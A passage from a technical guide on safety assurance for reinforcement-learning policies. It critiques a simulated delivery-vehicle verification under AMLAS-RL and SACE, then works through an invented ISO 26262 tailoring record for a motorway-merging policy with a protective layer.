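| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
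| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the internal tests, the general verification and the model check all agreed with the requirements, but they judged that the vehicle failed SR1 and SR2 when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They advised going back to Stage 3 to reconsider all three plans, so the policy never reached deployment. For Stage 6, they described only what the team would do, such as checking whether the vehicle had learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which might damage its cargo.

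About 32% of the internal missions ended in neither an arrival nor a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 units on average, which suggests that many of the other vehicles were stuck or circling, not just slow. A vehicle that stops inside an unsafe zone keeps exposing its cargo to harm, but this time is not counted because the trial has ended. A team should examine these missions before relying on any of the averages.

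### Is the success rate at least 60%?

The developers counted 602 arrivals in 1,000 missions as meeting SR1. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the same binomial formula as for the parking policy, is about 57% to 63%. A policy that succeeds only 58% of the time would do at least this well in about 8% of such tests. The interval for the general verification is 56% to 65%, so that result is no more conclusive.

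If the policy kept succeeding in 60.4% of missions, the team would need about 40,000 missions to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%. A policy that succeeded in 65% of missions would need only about 250. A simulator can run 40,000 missions, but for tests on a physical vehicle, the team would do better to improve the policy until its success rate is well above 60%.

The 57.6% success rate near the obstacle is also uncertain, with an interval of about 51% to 64%, so it doesn't show that the policy violates SR1 in those conditions. It's also unclear whether SR1 applies to those conditions separately, because the requirement concerns missions in general and those conditions were deliberately difficult.

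The evidence for SR3 is better. The general verification recorded 27 collisions in 500 missions, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 7.4%, well below the permitted 10%. Near the obstacle, 19 collisions in 250 missions give an upper limit of about 11%, so the team can't yet claim that the policy meets SR3 from those starting positions. (The 7.56% from the internal tests needs correcting or explaining, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 missions.)

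### An average time and a limit on each mission

SR2 limits the time each mission can spend in unsafe zones, but the test results are only averages, which individual missions can exceed, as with the cost limit in a CMDP. In the worst case, every mission that broke the limit would spend 21 steps in unsafe zones and the others would spend none. The general verification's average of 15.51 steps would then mean that $15.51/21$, or 74%, of missions broke the limit.

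The average near the obstacle was 23.48 steps, so at least one mission in the targeted tests must have exceeded 20 steps and violated SR2. A low average would not have proved that the policy complied. SR2 is the only requirement that the results clearly show the policy failing.

The remedy takes almost no extra work, because the simulator already measures the time on each mission. The team should report how many missions exceeded 20 steps and by how much. It should also decide whether the limit applies to cumulative time or to each visit to a zone. The hazard analysis refers to cumulative time, but someone could read SR2 as a limit on each visit, in which case a vehicle could make five visits of 15 steps each and still comply.

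### What the model check adds

The verification team used tests to build the mathematical model for its model checking. Model checking normally means examining every possible behaviour of such a model, so it sounds like stronger evidence than a set of tests. The team reduced each moment of a mission to four facts: the vehicle's status, remaining energy, distance from the obstacle and distance from an unsafe zone. It planned to use 5,000 simulated missions to estimate how often each such state led to each other state. A program called PRISM would then calculate the probability of arriving or crashing.

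The paper gives the vehicle's status, $m$, the value 2 for a collision and 3 for an arrival. But the properties it prints for SR1 and SR3 are

$$\mathcal{P}[m=2]\ge 0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{P}[m=3]\le 0.1$$

Taken literally, these require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions and arrive on no more than 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably confined to the paper. If the same mistake were in PRISM's input, a policy that usually crashed would pass the check. A team can guard against this by first confirming that a policy it knows to be bad fails.

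Even with the right formulas, the model check adds little to the 5,000 missions. Every mission starts with 250 units of energy and loses one per step, so the remaining energy acts as a clock. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 missions are in a particular state after 40 steps, and 30 of those crash on the next step. The model calculates the probability of this crash as

$$\frac{100}{5000}\times\frac{30}{100}=\frac{30}{5000}$$

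which is just the proportion of missions that crashed that way. If the model has a separate state for each energy level, the same cancellation happens at every step. The calculated 60.4% is then simply the proportion of the 5,000 missions in which the vehicle arrived, with an interval of about 59% to 62%. Even this larger sample doesn't establish a rate of at least 60%.

A model like this could be more useful for finding the states from which a crash is most likely, so that the team can concentrate its tests there. But it doesn't record which way the vehicle is heading, so a vehicle driving towards the obstacle and one driving away from it at the same distance count as being in the same state. The model would therefore underestimate the danger for the first and overestimate it for the second. Imrie and colleagues recognise that a team must check whether such a simplified model still captures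 the important features of the system.

All these results come from the simulator used to train the policy. Imrie and colleagues say that this simulator can capture the vehicle and its environment perfectly, which is easy to claim because the vehicle exists only in simulation. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, which will require evidence about how the simulator differs from the robot.

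### Why the failed verification is useful

Despite these weaknesses, the example shows the value of independent, targeted verification. The developers saw nothing wrong in 1,000 random missions, and another 500 random missions gave nearly the same averages. The problem appeared only when people who had not developed the policy chose a difficult starting position, and it took them just 250 missions to find it.

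The process also gave the team a clear reason not to proceed. The requirements existed before the policy, so the developers couldn't quietly choose limits to suit it.

The safety case published by Imrie and colleagues is incomplete because, for brevity, it omits the argument that each stage should produce. It includes requirements, plans and results, but not the finished diagrams that would connect them. Sivakumar provides finished diagrams with little evidence to support them. A project team can learn from both, but it has to produce its own diagrams and evidence.

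### The safety case for the whole system

AMLAS-RL takes the system's safety requirements as its starting point. To justify them, a team can use another method from the University of York, known as SACE. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
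3. Write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to be safe.
4. Derive safety requirements.
5. Assure the design.
6. Manage hazardous failures.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended context.
8. Verify the system.

The method runs alongside an ordinary system-safety process and covers the work down to subsystem requirements. AMLAS then covers any component that uses machine learning. AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, so a team with a reinforcement-learning policy would use AMLAS-RL instead. The component's top claim, that the policy meets its requirements, becomes one of many supporting claims in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

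SACE's diagrams also mark places where the team has to justify its confidence in the material behind a claim. For example, a team that claims the vehicle handles every hazardous scenario on a list must also explain why it believes the list is sufficiently complete. In the delivery example, this would draw attention to SR3, which allows a collision on every tenth mission even though the training plan treats collisions as catastrophic. The paper doesn't explain why the people who retrieve damaged vehicles should accept that rate. AMLAS-RL can show that a policy's collision rate stays below 10%, but not that 10% is low enough. SACE calls for the team to validate the requirement, but as with AMLAS-RL, someone else must still decide what "sufficiently safe" means.

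In Stage 7, the team would need to decide what the vehicle should do if it meets two obstacles, because the policy trained with only one and the component's tests don't cover this case. Unlike many machines, this vehicle may not be able to rely on stopping, because its cargo remains at risk if it stops in an unsafe zone. The fallback may have to drive it out of the zone first. The vehicle must also recognise that it has left its intended context, which may be difficult if its sensors measure only the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction.

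The current version of SACE, 1.1, is dated 27 July 2026. It mainly changes Stage 8, where it renames the documents the team produces, revises their descriptions, and updates the argument pattern for verification. A team that started its safety case with the 2022 version should check its references to Stage 8.

SACE's top claim covers the system's entire operational life, but its activities end before deployment. The team therefore needs its own way to keep the claim true after release, using field records and renewed evidence for each new version of the policy. SACE also covers only one autonomous system at a time. If a warehouse runs several delivery vehicles, each becomes a moving obstacle for the others, and the team needs a further analysis of how their policies behave together.

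## A worked tailoring record for one policy

A safety case needs a reason for every activity the team changed, and a tailoring record collects those reasons. The record below applies the six-step tailoring procedure to one complete policy. The car, the project and their figures are invented, but the rules come from ISO 26262.

### The car and its hazards

A passenger car joins motorways by itself. Ten times a second, a frozen neural network receives the car's speed, the remaining length of the acceleration lane, and the distance and speed of up to six nearby vehicles. It outputs a target speed and the gap the car should enter. The team trained it by reinforcement learning because good merging depends on how other drivers respond, which nobody could write as rules. Conventional software steers, accelerates and brakes. A hand-written protective layer can block a lane change and can stop the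 car before the acceleration lane ends.

The operating domain is motorways with traffic moving at 60 to 120 km/h, acceleration lanes at least 250 metres long, and dry or wet roads without ice, snow or roadworks.

The main hazard is that the car enters the motorway too close in front of a faster vehicle. The team rates its severity S3 (survival uncertain), its exposure E4 (high probability) and its controllability C2 (normally controllable, because the driver behind can usually brake). This combination gives ASIL C in the ISO 26262 table reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). The safety requirement is that the car must never force the vehicle behind to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and an entry that does so is called an unsafe entry.

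A second hazard is that the car stops needlessly at the end of the acceleration lane and another vehicle runs into it. The team rates this ASIL B.

To enforce the first requirement, the layer calculates the smallest acceptable distance $g$ to the vehicle behind. If that vehicle is closing at $c$ metres per second, its driver takes one second to react, and 5 metres should remain at the end, then

$$g\ \ge\ c+\frac{c^2}{2\times 3}+5$$

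At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the car needs a gap of 24 metres behind it. If no gap is large enough, the layer starts braking with 125 metres of lane left. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect and needs another 104 metres to stop gently.

### Can the layer carry all the integrity?

ASIL decomposition lets a team use two independent elements that each meet the same safety requirement, and develop at least one of them to a lower ASIL. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) allows two ways to split an ASIL C requirement. One element can take ASIL B and the other ASIL A, or one can keep ASIL C while the other takes QM (quality management), for which the company's ordinary quality process can be enough. Each element's label keeps the original level in brackets, as in QM(C). The current edition of Part 9, ISO's *Road vehicles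 — Functional safety* (2018), still has a clause on decomposition and adds an annex on identifying dependent failures, so a real project should work from that edition.

Giving the layer ASIL C and the policy QM would leave the team almost nothing to tailor. Engineers know how to develop the layer to ASIL C because it is short and conventional, and hardly any of Part 6 would apply to the policy. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes the same arrangement under IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts for vehicles. The monitor takes the original integrity level, and the learned component counts as unrelated to safety once the team has analysed the failures that could affect both and removed their causes.

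Decomposition requires that each element comply with the original requirement by itself and that the elements be sufficiently independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) restates these two conditions for automated vehicles.

Under the first condition, even a QM policy must choose safe gaps without help. A policy trained with the layer switched on may never have learned to do this. A wheeled robot trained with a filter, for example, drove through its obstacle once researchers removed the filter. The team therefore trains and tests the policy with the layer off. The layer must also be able to prevent an unsafe entry on its own. Switching off the policy isn't enough, because the car is still running out of lane at 90 km/h. In such cases ISO requires the team to show that the redundant elements will be available when needed.

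Independence is harder to show because the team has to rule out common causes that defeat both elements and cascading failures in which one element disables the other. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the team can't do this, both elements inherit the original ASIL. The paper also extends the analysis from faults to SOTIF shortcomings, which matters here because a sensor can give both elements misleading data while working as designed.

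In the team's first design, the policy and the layer used the same rear radar. Suppose a vehicle is closing at 8 metres per second but the radar reports 4. The layer's formula requires a gap of only 12 metres, so if the policy chooses a 12-metre gap, the layer permits it. After a second's reaction time, the driver behind has 4 metres left and must brake at 8 metres per second squared, about the most a car can manage on a dry road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an analysis of the separation between a learned sensor and the guard that checks it, so that one cause can't make both fail.

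A second radar doesn't help if both radars feed the same world model, the software's list of surrounding vehicles and the lanes they occupy. On a curved slip road, that software might put the approaching vehicle in the wrong lane, and then the policy and the layer would both act as if the motorway were empty. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a monitor that requires a majority of independent perception paths to confirm each object in a zone around the car. This can expose a false detection by one path. But the check starts from a detected object, so it can't reveal a motorcycle that every path missed.

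Elements with nothing physical in common can still share an assumption. The simulated drivers in training and the layer's formula both used a reaction time of one second. If a real driver takes two seconds, the 24-metre gap leaves 8 metres for braking, and the driver must brake at 4 metres per second squared just to avoid contact.

The team gives the layer its own radars from another manufacturer, its own simple tracking software and its own processor, so that a slow network can't delay it. It also raises the layer's reaction time to two seconds, which increases the required gap from 24 to 32 metres and will make the layer refuse more merges.

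Even with these changes, a function rated QM can still be hazardous. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a case in which a hands-off driving feature wrongly places the car on a nearby motorway and offers to take over the steering. They rated the unintended activation QM under ISO 26262, but their SOTIF analysis found a hazard that required a residual-risk assessment. The merging policy needs SOTIF work even more, because it would be QM only if something else guards against an ASIL C hazard, whereas the hazard in their case was itself rated low.

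ISO requires the team to consider each safety requirement individually, and the layer does not protect against the second hazard, needless stops. When the policy delays until the lane runs out, the layer itself stops the car. The policy therefore keeps ASIL B for this requirement, however independent the layer is.

The team adopts ASIL C(C) for the layer and QM(C) for the policy on the first requirement, and ASIL B for the policy on the second. The switch that determines which command reaches the brakes stays at ASIL C, because decomposition generally doesn't apply to switching elements. The team also grades the policy's replacement activities at ASIL C, which is higher than the scheme requires. If the independence argument later fails, the policy will revert to ASIL C, and the team will at least have done those activities at that grade.

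### Eight activities

ISO lets a team claim compliance without following a requirement if planned tailoring shows that the requirement does not apply, or if an assessed rationale shows that non-compliance is acceptable. The record must make clear which of these the team is using.

| Activity | Purpose | Decision | Substitute or addition | Pass criterion | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
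| Requirements specification | State what the software must do, so that others can test it | Reinterpret | Limits on complete merges, such as the braking forced on the vehicle behind | Every limit has a number, a hazard and a test | No rule defines the best gap |
| Design review | Find faults before anyone builds on them | Reinterpret | Review of the inputs, the reward function and the score used to choose among trained policies | Reviewers find no way to score higher by breaking a limit | Nobody can review the weights |
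| Coding rules | Prevent confusion that hides bugs | Keep for written code; drop for the weights | None, because nobody writes or edits the weights by hand | No unexplained violations | Tidy training code can still produce a bad policy |
| Structural coverage | Show that the tests are complete and nothing unintended is present | Keep for written code; replace for the weights | Scenario combinations, planted faults and reordered inputs | In the full entry below | No equivalent exists |
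| Unit test | Show that a unit meets its specification | Reinterpret | Complete simulated merges with the layer off | No unsafe entry in 30,000 merges; every output within 50 milliseconds | The true rate could still be 1 in 10,000 |
| Integration test | Show that the parts work together | Keep | Extra runs that pair the layer with deliberately bad policies | No unsafe entries; with the real policy, at most one needless stop per 1,000 merges | Real drivers may do things nobody tested |
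| Tool confidence | Prevent faulty tools from causing or hiding faults in the product | Keep | Extension to the simulator and training code | In the full entry below | Few comparisons with real merges |
| Change management | Assess every change before release | Keep | Control of the weights, reward function and simulator; old and new policies run through the same merges | No release without renewed approval | Retraining can alter any behaviour |

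The team uses planned tailoring to drop the coding rules for the network's weights. People still need to understand what the network does, but the record covers that under design review, where a gap remains.

The design review covers the score used to choose among trained policies because that score contains safety decisions. Borg and colleagues learned this when they built their pedestrian-braking system, and concluded that the whole project team must agree on the trade-offs. If the merging team sets the score so that saving one second offsets a little extra braking by another driver, the safety engineers should know.

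Most of the pass criteria are numbers because SCSC expects users of its guidance to describe and justify how they interpret words such as "adequate".

### The entry for structural coverage

Salay and Czarnecki quote Part 6's two purposes for measuring coverage: to evaluate the completeness of the test cases and to demonstrate that there is no unintended functionality. The team keeps branch coverage and MC/DC for the layer, for the code that prepares the inputs, and for the code that runs the network. For the behaviour held in the weights, it replaces these metrics with three checks, all run with the layer off.

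1. **Scenario combinations.** The testers sort merges by traffic speed (three bands), closing speed (four), gap length (four), lane left (three), road surface (two) and whether the driver behind slows down, keeps going or speeds up. This gives $3\times4\times4\times3\times2\times3=864$ combinations. They run each one 500 times with random variation and allow at most one unsafe entry, which puts the 95% upper limit on that combination's failure rate just below 1%. At 20 seconds each, the 432,000 merges take 100 simulators a day.

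2. **Planted faults.** A separate group produces 20 bad policies, for example by training without wet roads or without drivers who speed up. The scenario combinations must expose all 20.

3. **Reordered inputs.** The testers swap the order in which two vehicles appear in the network's input, 100,000 times. The chosen gap must never change, because the order means nothing on the road.

The third check looks for a problem that *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) illustrates with an agent on a grid. The programmer may think the agent has learned to reach the goal square when it has really learned to reach a green square. Similarly, if the simulator always lists the fastest vehicle first, the merging policy might learn to give way to whichever vehicle is first on the list. In the car, where the list is in a different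 order, it would give way to the wrong one.

The team records that these checks, even together, are not equivalent to structural coverage, because they depend on someone thinking of the right characteristics, faults and swaps. Even if the tests expose all 20 planted faults, they could miss up to 14% of similar ones. The team also considered neuron coverage and rejected it for lack of evidence.

The team therefore claims acceptable non-compliance for this entry. For the first hazard, it argues that the layer blocks a dangerous gap regardless of why the policy chose it. It can't make that argument for the second hazard, because the layer doesn't prevent the stop. It only reduces the harm by stopping the car gently and switching on the warning lights. A named executive decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

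### The entry for the simulator and training code

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has the team judge each tool for its intended use. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Analog Devices' guide *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the scale for error detection. TD1 means high confidence that the project will prevent or detect a wrong output, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). TCL1 requires no qualification of the tool, and TCL3, the highest number, indicates the least confidence.

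A simulator used for both training and testing is more dangerous than a compiler, because a single fault can cause the policy to learn unsafe behavior and also keep the tests from revealing it. If a compiler produces a wrong instruction, a later test may catch it. Suppose a programming error lets the simulated drivers read the policy's chosen gap from memory, so that they start braking before the car signals. The policy learns to push into small gaps because the simulated drivers make room for it, and it passes its simulated tests for the same reason.

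All four uses in the table have an impact of TI2.

| Tool and use | Possible fault | How the team would detect it | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, in training | Drivers brake before the car signals | Second simulator with separately written drivers; track tests | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Simulator, in final tests | The same fault hides unsafe entries | Track tests, which are few | TD3 | TCL3 |
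| Training code | The program discards the last step before each crash, so the policy never receives the penalty | Tests against the safety limits | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Program that transfers the weights to the car's computer | Rounding changes the chosen gap | A million identical inputs run through both versions | TD1 | TCL1 |

The last check is a back-to-back comparison, one of the unit-test methods in Part 6. It works well for this transfer because the trained network and its copy in the car should produce the same outputs for the same inputs. Salay and Czarnecki judged the method inapplicable to learned components because it compares a design model with the code written from it.

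The team can't satisfy this entry with a certificate from the simulator's supplier. Roberto Bagnara stresses in his slides, *The Qualification of Software Tools*, that engineers can qualify a tool only in the context of its actual use, and that the final responsibility lies with the user. A supplier may have tested the simulator's tyre model thoroughly without considering how drivers react to a merging car.

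To qualify the simulator, the team first tests the simulator's traffic code on small cases with known answers. It then measures how drivers on real slip roads respond to merging cars, and compares their responses with those of the simulated drivers. Finally, it runs 60 merges on a test track, covering all the conditions of the operating domain, and repeats each one in the simulator. The criterion is that no merge may pass in the simulator but fail on the track.

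Even after sixty successful pairs, such a disagreement could still occur in up to 5% of merges. The drivers on the track also know that an experimental car is about to pull in front of them, so they probably react faster than members of the public would. The team records both points as the remaining gap.

Simulation may also produce too few needless stops. Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data particularly limited the validity of their negative examples, the ones with no pedestrian to detect. A simulated merge with nothing wrong may similarly lack the stray radar echoes and unusual trailers that can trigger such stops on a real motorway. The team will count needless stops on public roads with a safety driver before release.

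This entry also replaces the data documents in ISO/PAS 8800, which Abbaspour and colleagues say apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning.

### How a reviewer would attack the record

The reviewer could challenge the ASIL first. The C2 rating assumes that the driver behind can usually avoid a collision, but this depends partly on the policy. If the policy tends to choose gaps that only an alert driver can cope with, the rating becomes C3, the table gives ASIL D, and the team has graded everything too low. The team would need measurements of how drivers responded to this policy, not to human drivers merging.

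A correct ASIL doesn't show that the car merges as safely as a human driver. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that the ASIL table has a built-in criterion of acceptable risk, and that its levels can be too strict or too lenient when the goal is to do better than human drivers. The reviewer should ask for a separate comparison with human drivers.

The reviewer would then look for anything the policy and the layer still share, and would find that both use the map to work out how much lane is left. If new roadworks have shortened the lane by 60 metres, the layer starts braking with 65 metres left instead of 125. After the 10-metre delay, it has to brake at 5.7 metres per second squared, nearly twice the intended rate, with traffic behind. The operating domain excludes roadworks, but the car can't apply that limit if its map is out of date.

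*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by engineers who helped develop the standard, warns that companies don't always apply decomposition as intended. Decomposition is meant to address systematic failures and does not reduce the requirements on random hardware failures. The reviewer should therefore check that nobody has used the QM(C) label to justify cheaper hardware without repeating the hardware analysis.

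Another weakness is circular evidence. Suppose the developers used the layer's gap formula as a penalty in training, and the testers then counted a merge as safe if it satisfied that formula. The policy would have learned to satisfy the formula, including any mistake in it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that using one monitor as both a training signal and safety evidence destroys the independence the safety argument relies on. The paper calls for an independent monitor that judges the vehicle's executed behaviour. For this car, the testers should measure how hard the vehicle behind braked.

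The results on planted faults may overstate how well the tests find unknown faults. If the tests first exposed 17 of the 20 bad policies and the team then added scenarios until the tests exposed all 20, the final score would show only that the team can find faults it already knows about. The reviewer should ask for 20 new bad policies from people who haven't seen the revised tests.

### When to narrow the domain or withdraw the policy

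Narrowing the operating domain makes sense if the problem occurs only in conditions that the car can recognise or the team can exclude in advance. If simulator and track results differ only on wet roads, the team can restrict the policy to dry roads, provided the car reliably detects rain and standing water.

The map problem has a similar remedy. If the map can be wrong by up to 60 metres, the layer must start braking when the map shows 185 metres left. On a 250-metre lane, that leaves the policy only 65 metres, or 2.6 seconds at 25 metres per second, to find a gap. The team therefore raises the minimum lane length to 350 metres, which gives the policy 6.6 seconds. The team must also show that the map error never exceeds 60 metres, or give the layer its own way of detecting the end of the lane.

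The team would withdraw the policy if the layer turned out not to be independent and nobody could fix it. The policy would revert to ASIL C for the first hazard, and the justification for the structural-coverage gap would no longer hold, because it relies on the layer. Running more simulated merges wouldn't make that justification valid again.

Two other results would have the same consequence. If retrained policies kept failing the 30,000-merge test with the layer off, none of them would meet the original requirement by itself. And if the car made more than one needless stop per 1,000 merges on public roads, the project would expose people to a hazard the layer cannot prevent. The team agrees on these limits before testing.

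If the policy is withdrawn, the project could continue with a hand-written program that merges only into very long gaps and asks the driver to take over early if it finds none. It would be slower and more annoying in heavy traffic, but the team could develop it by ordinary methods.

### Who signs, and when the record is reopened

The safety engineer who wrote the record signs for its reasoning. The lead developer confirms that it describes the policy and its training correctly, and the head of testing confirms the results and the date the team set each criterion. The developer doesn't approve the substitutes, because they test the developer's own work.

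An independent assessor then reviews the record. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, lists the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case among the documents that need confirmation reviews. The assessor's required level of independence depends on the ASIL. According to the guideline, verbal statements are not enough. For this project, the team chooses an assessor who doesn't report to the project manager.

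An executive with the authority to stop the release signs last, following the American military practice of having a named official accept the remaining risk. The executive signs for two gaps, the untested behaviour in the weights and the needless stops, and receives a one-page explanation of how each could harm people on the road.

The team reopens the affected entries before it changes the weights, the layer, the sensors, the simulator or the operating domain. For new weights, it reopens the coverage entry in full, even if the developers changed only one number in the reward function.

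Events on the road can also reopen it. The team investigates every merge that forces another vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and suspends merging across the fleet if the cause could affect other cars. It also reviews the C2 rating after the first 10,000 merges on public roads, using measurements of how the drivers behind responded.

A change in the rules is another reason to reopen the record. ISO has marked the 2018 edition of Part 9 for revision and lists a working draft of its successor. If the new edition changes the conditions for decomposition, the team will need to check whether the policy can keep its QM(C) label. The team would also reopen the record if a coverage measure reliably exposed planted faults in driving policies, since they could no longer say that no equivalent exists.
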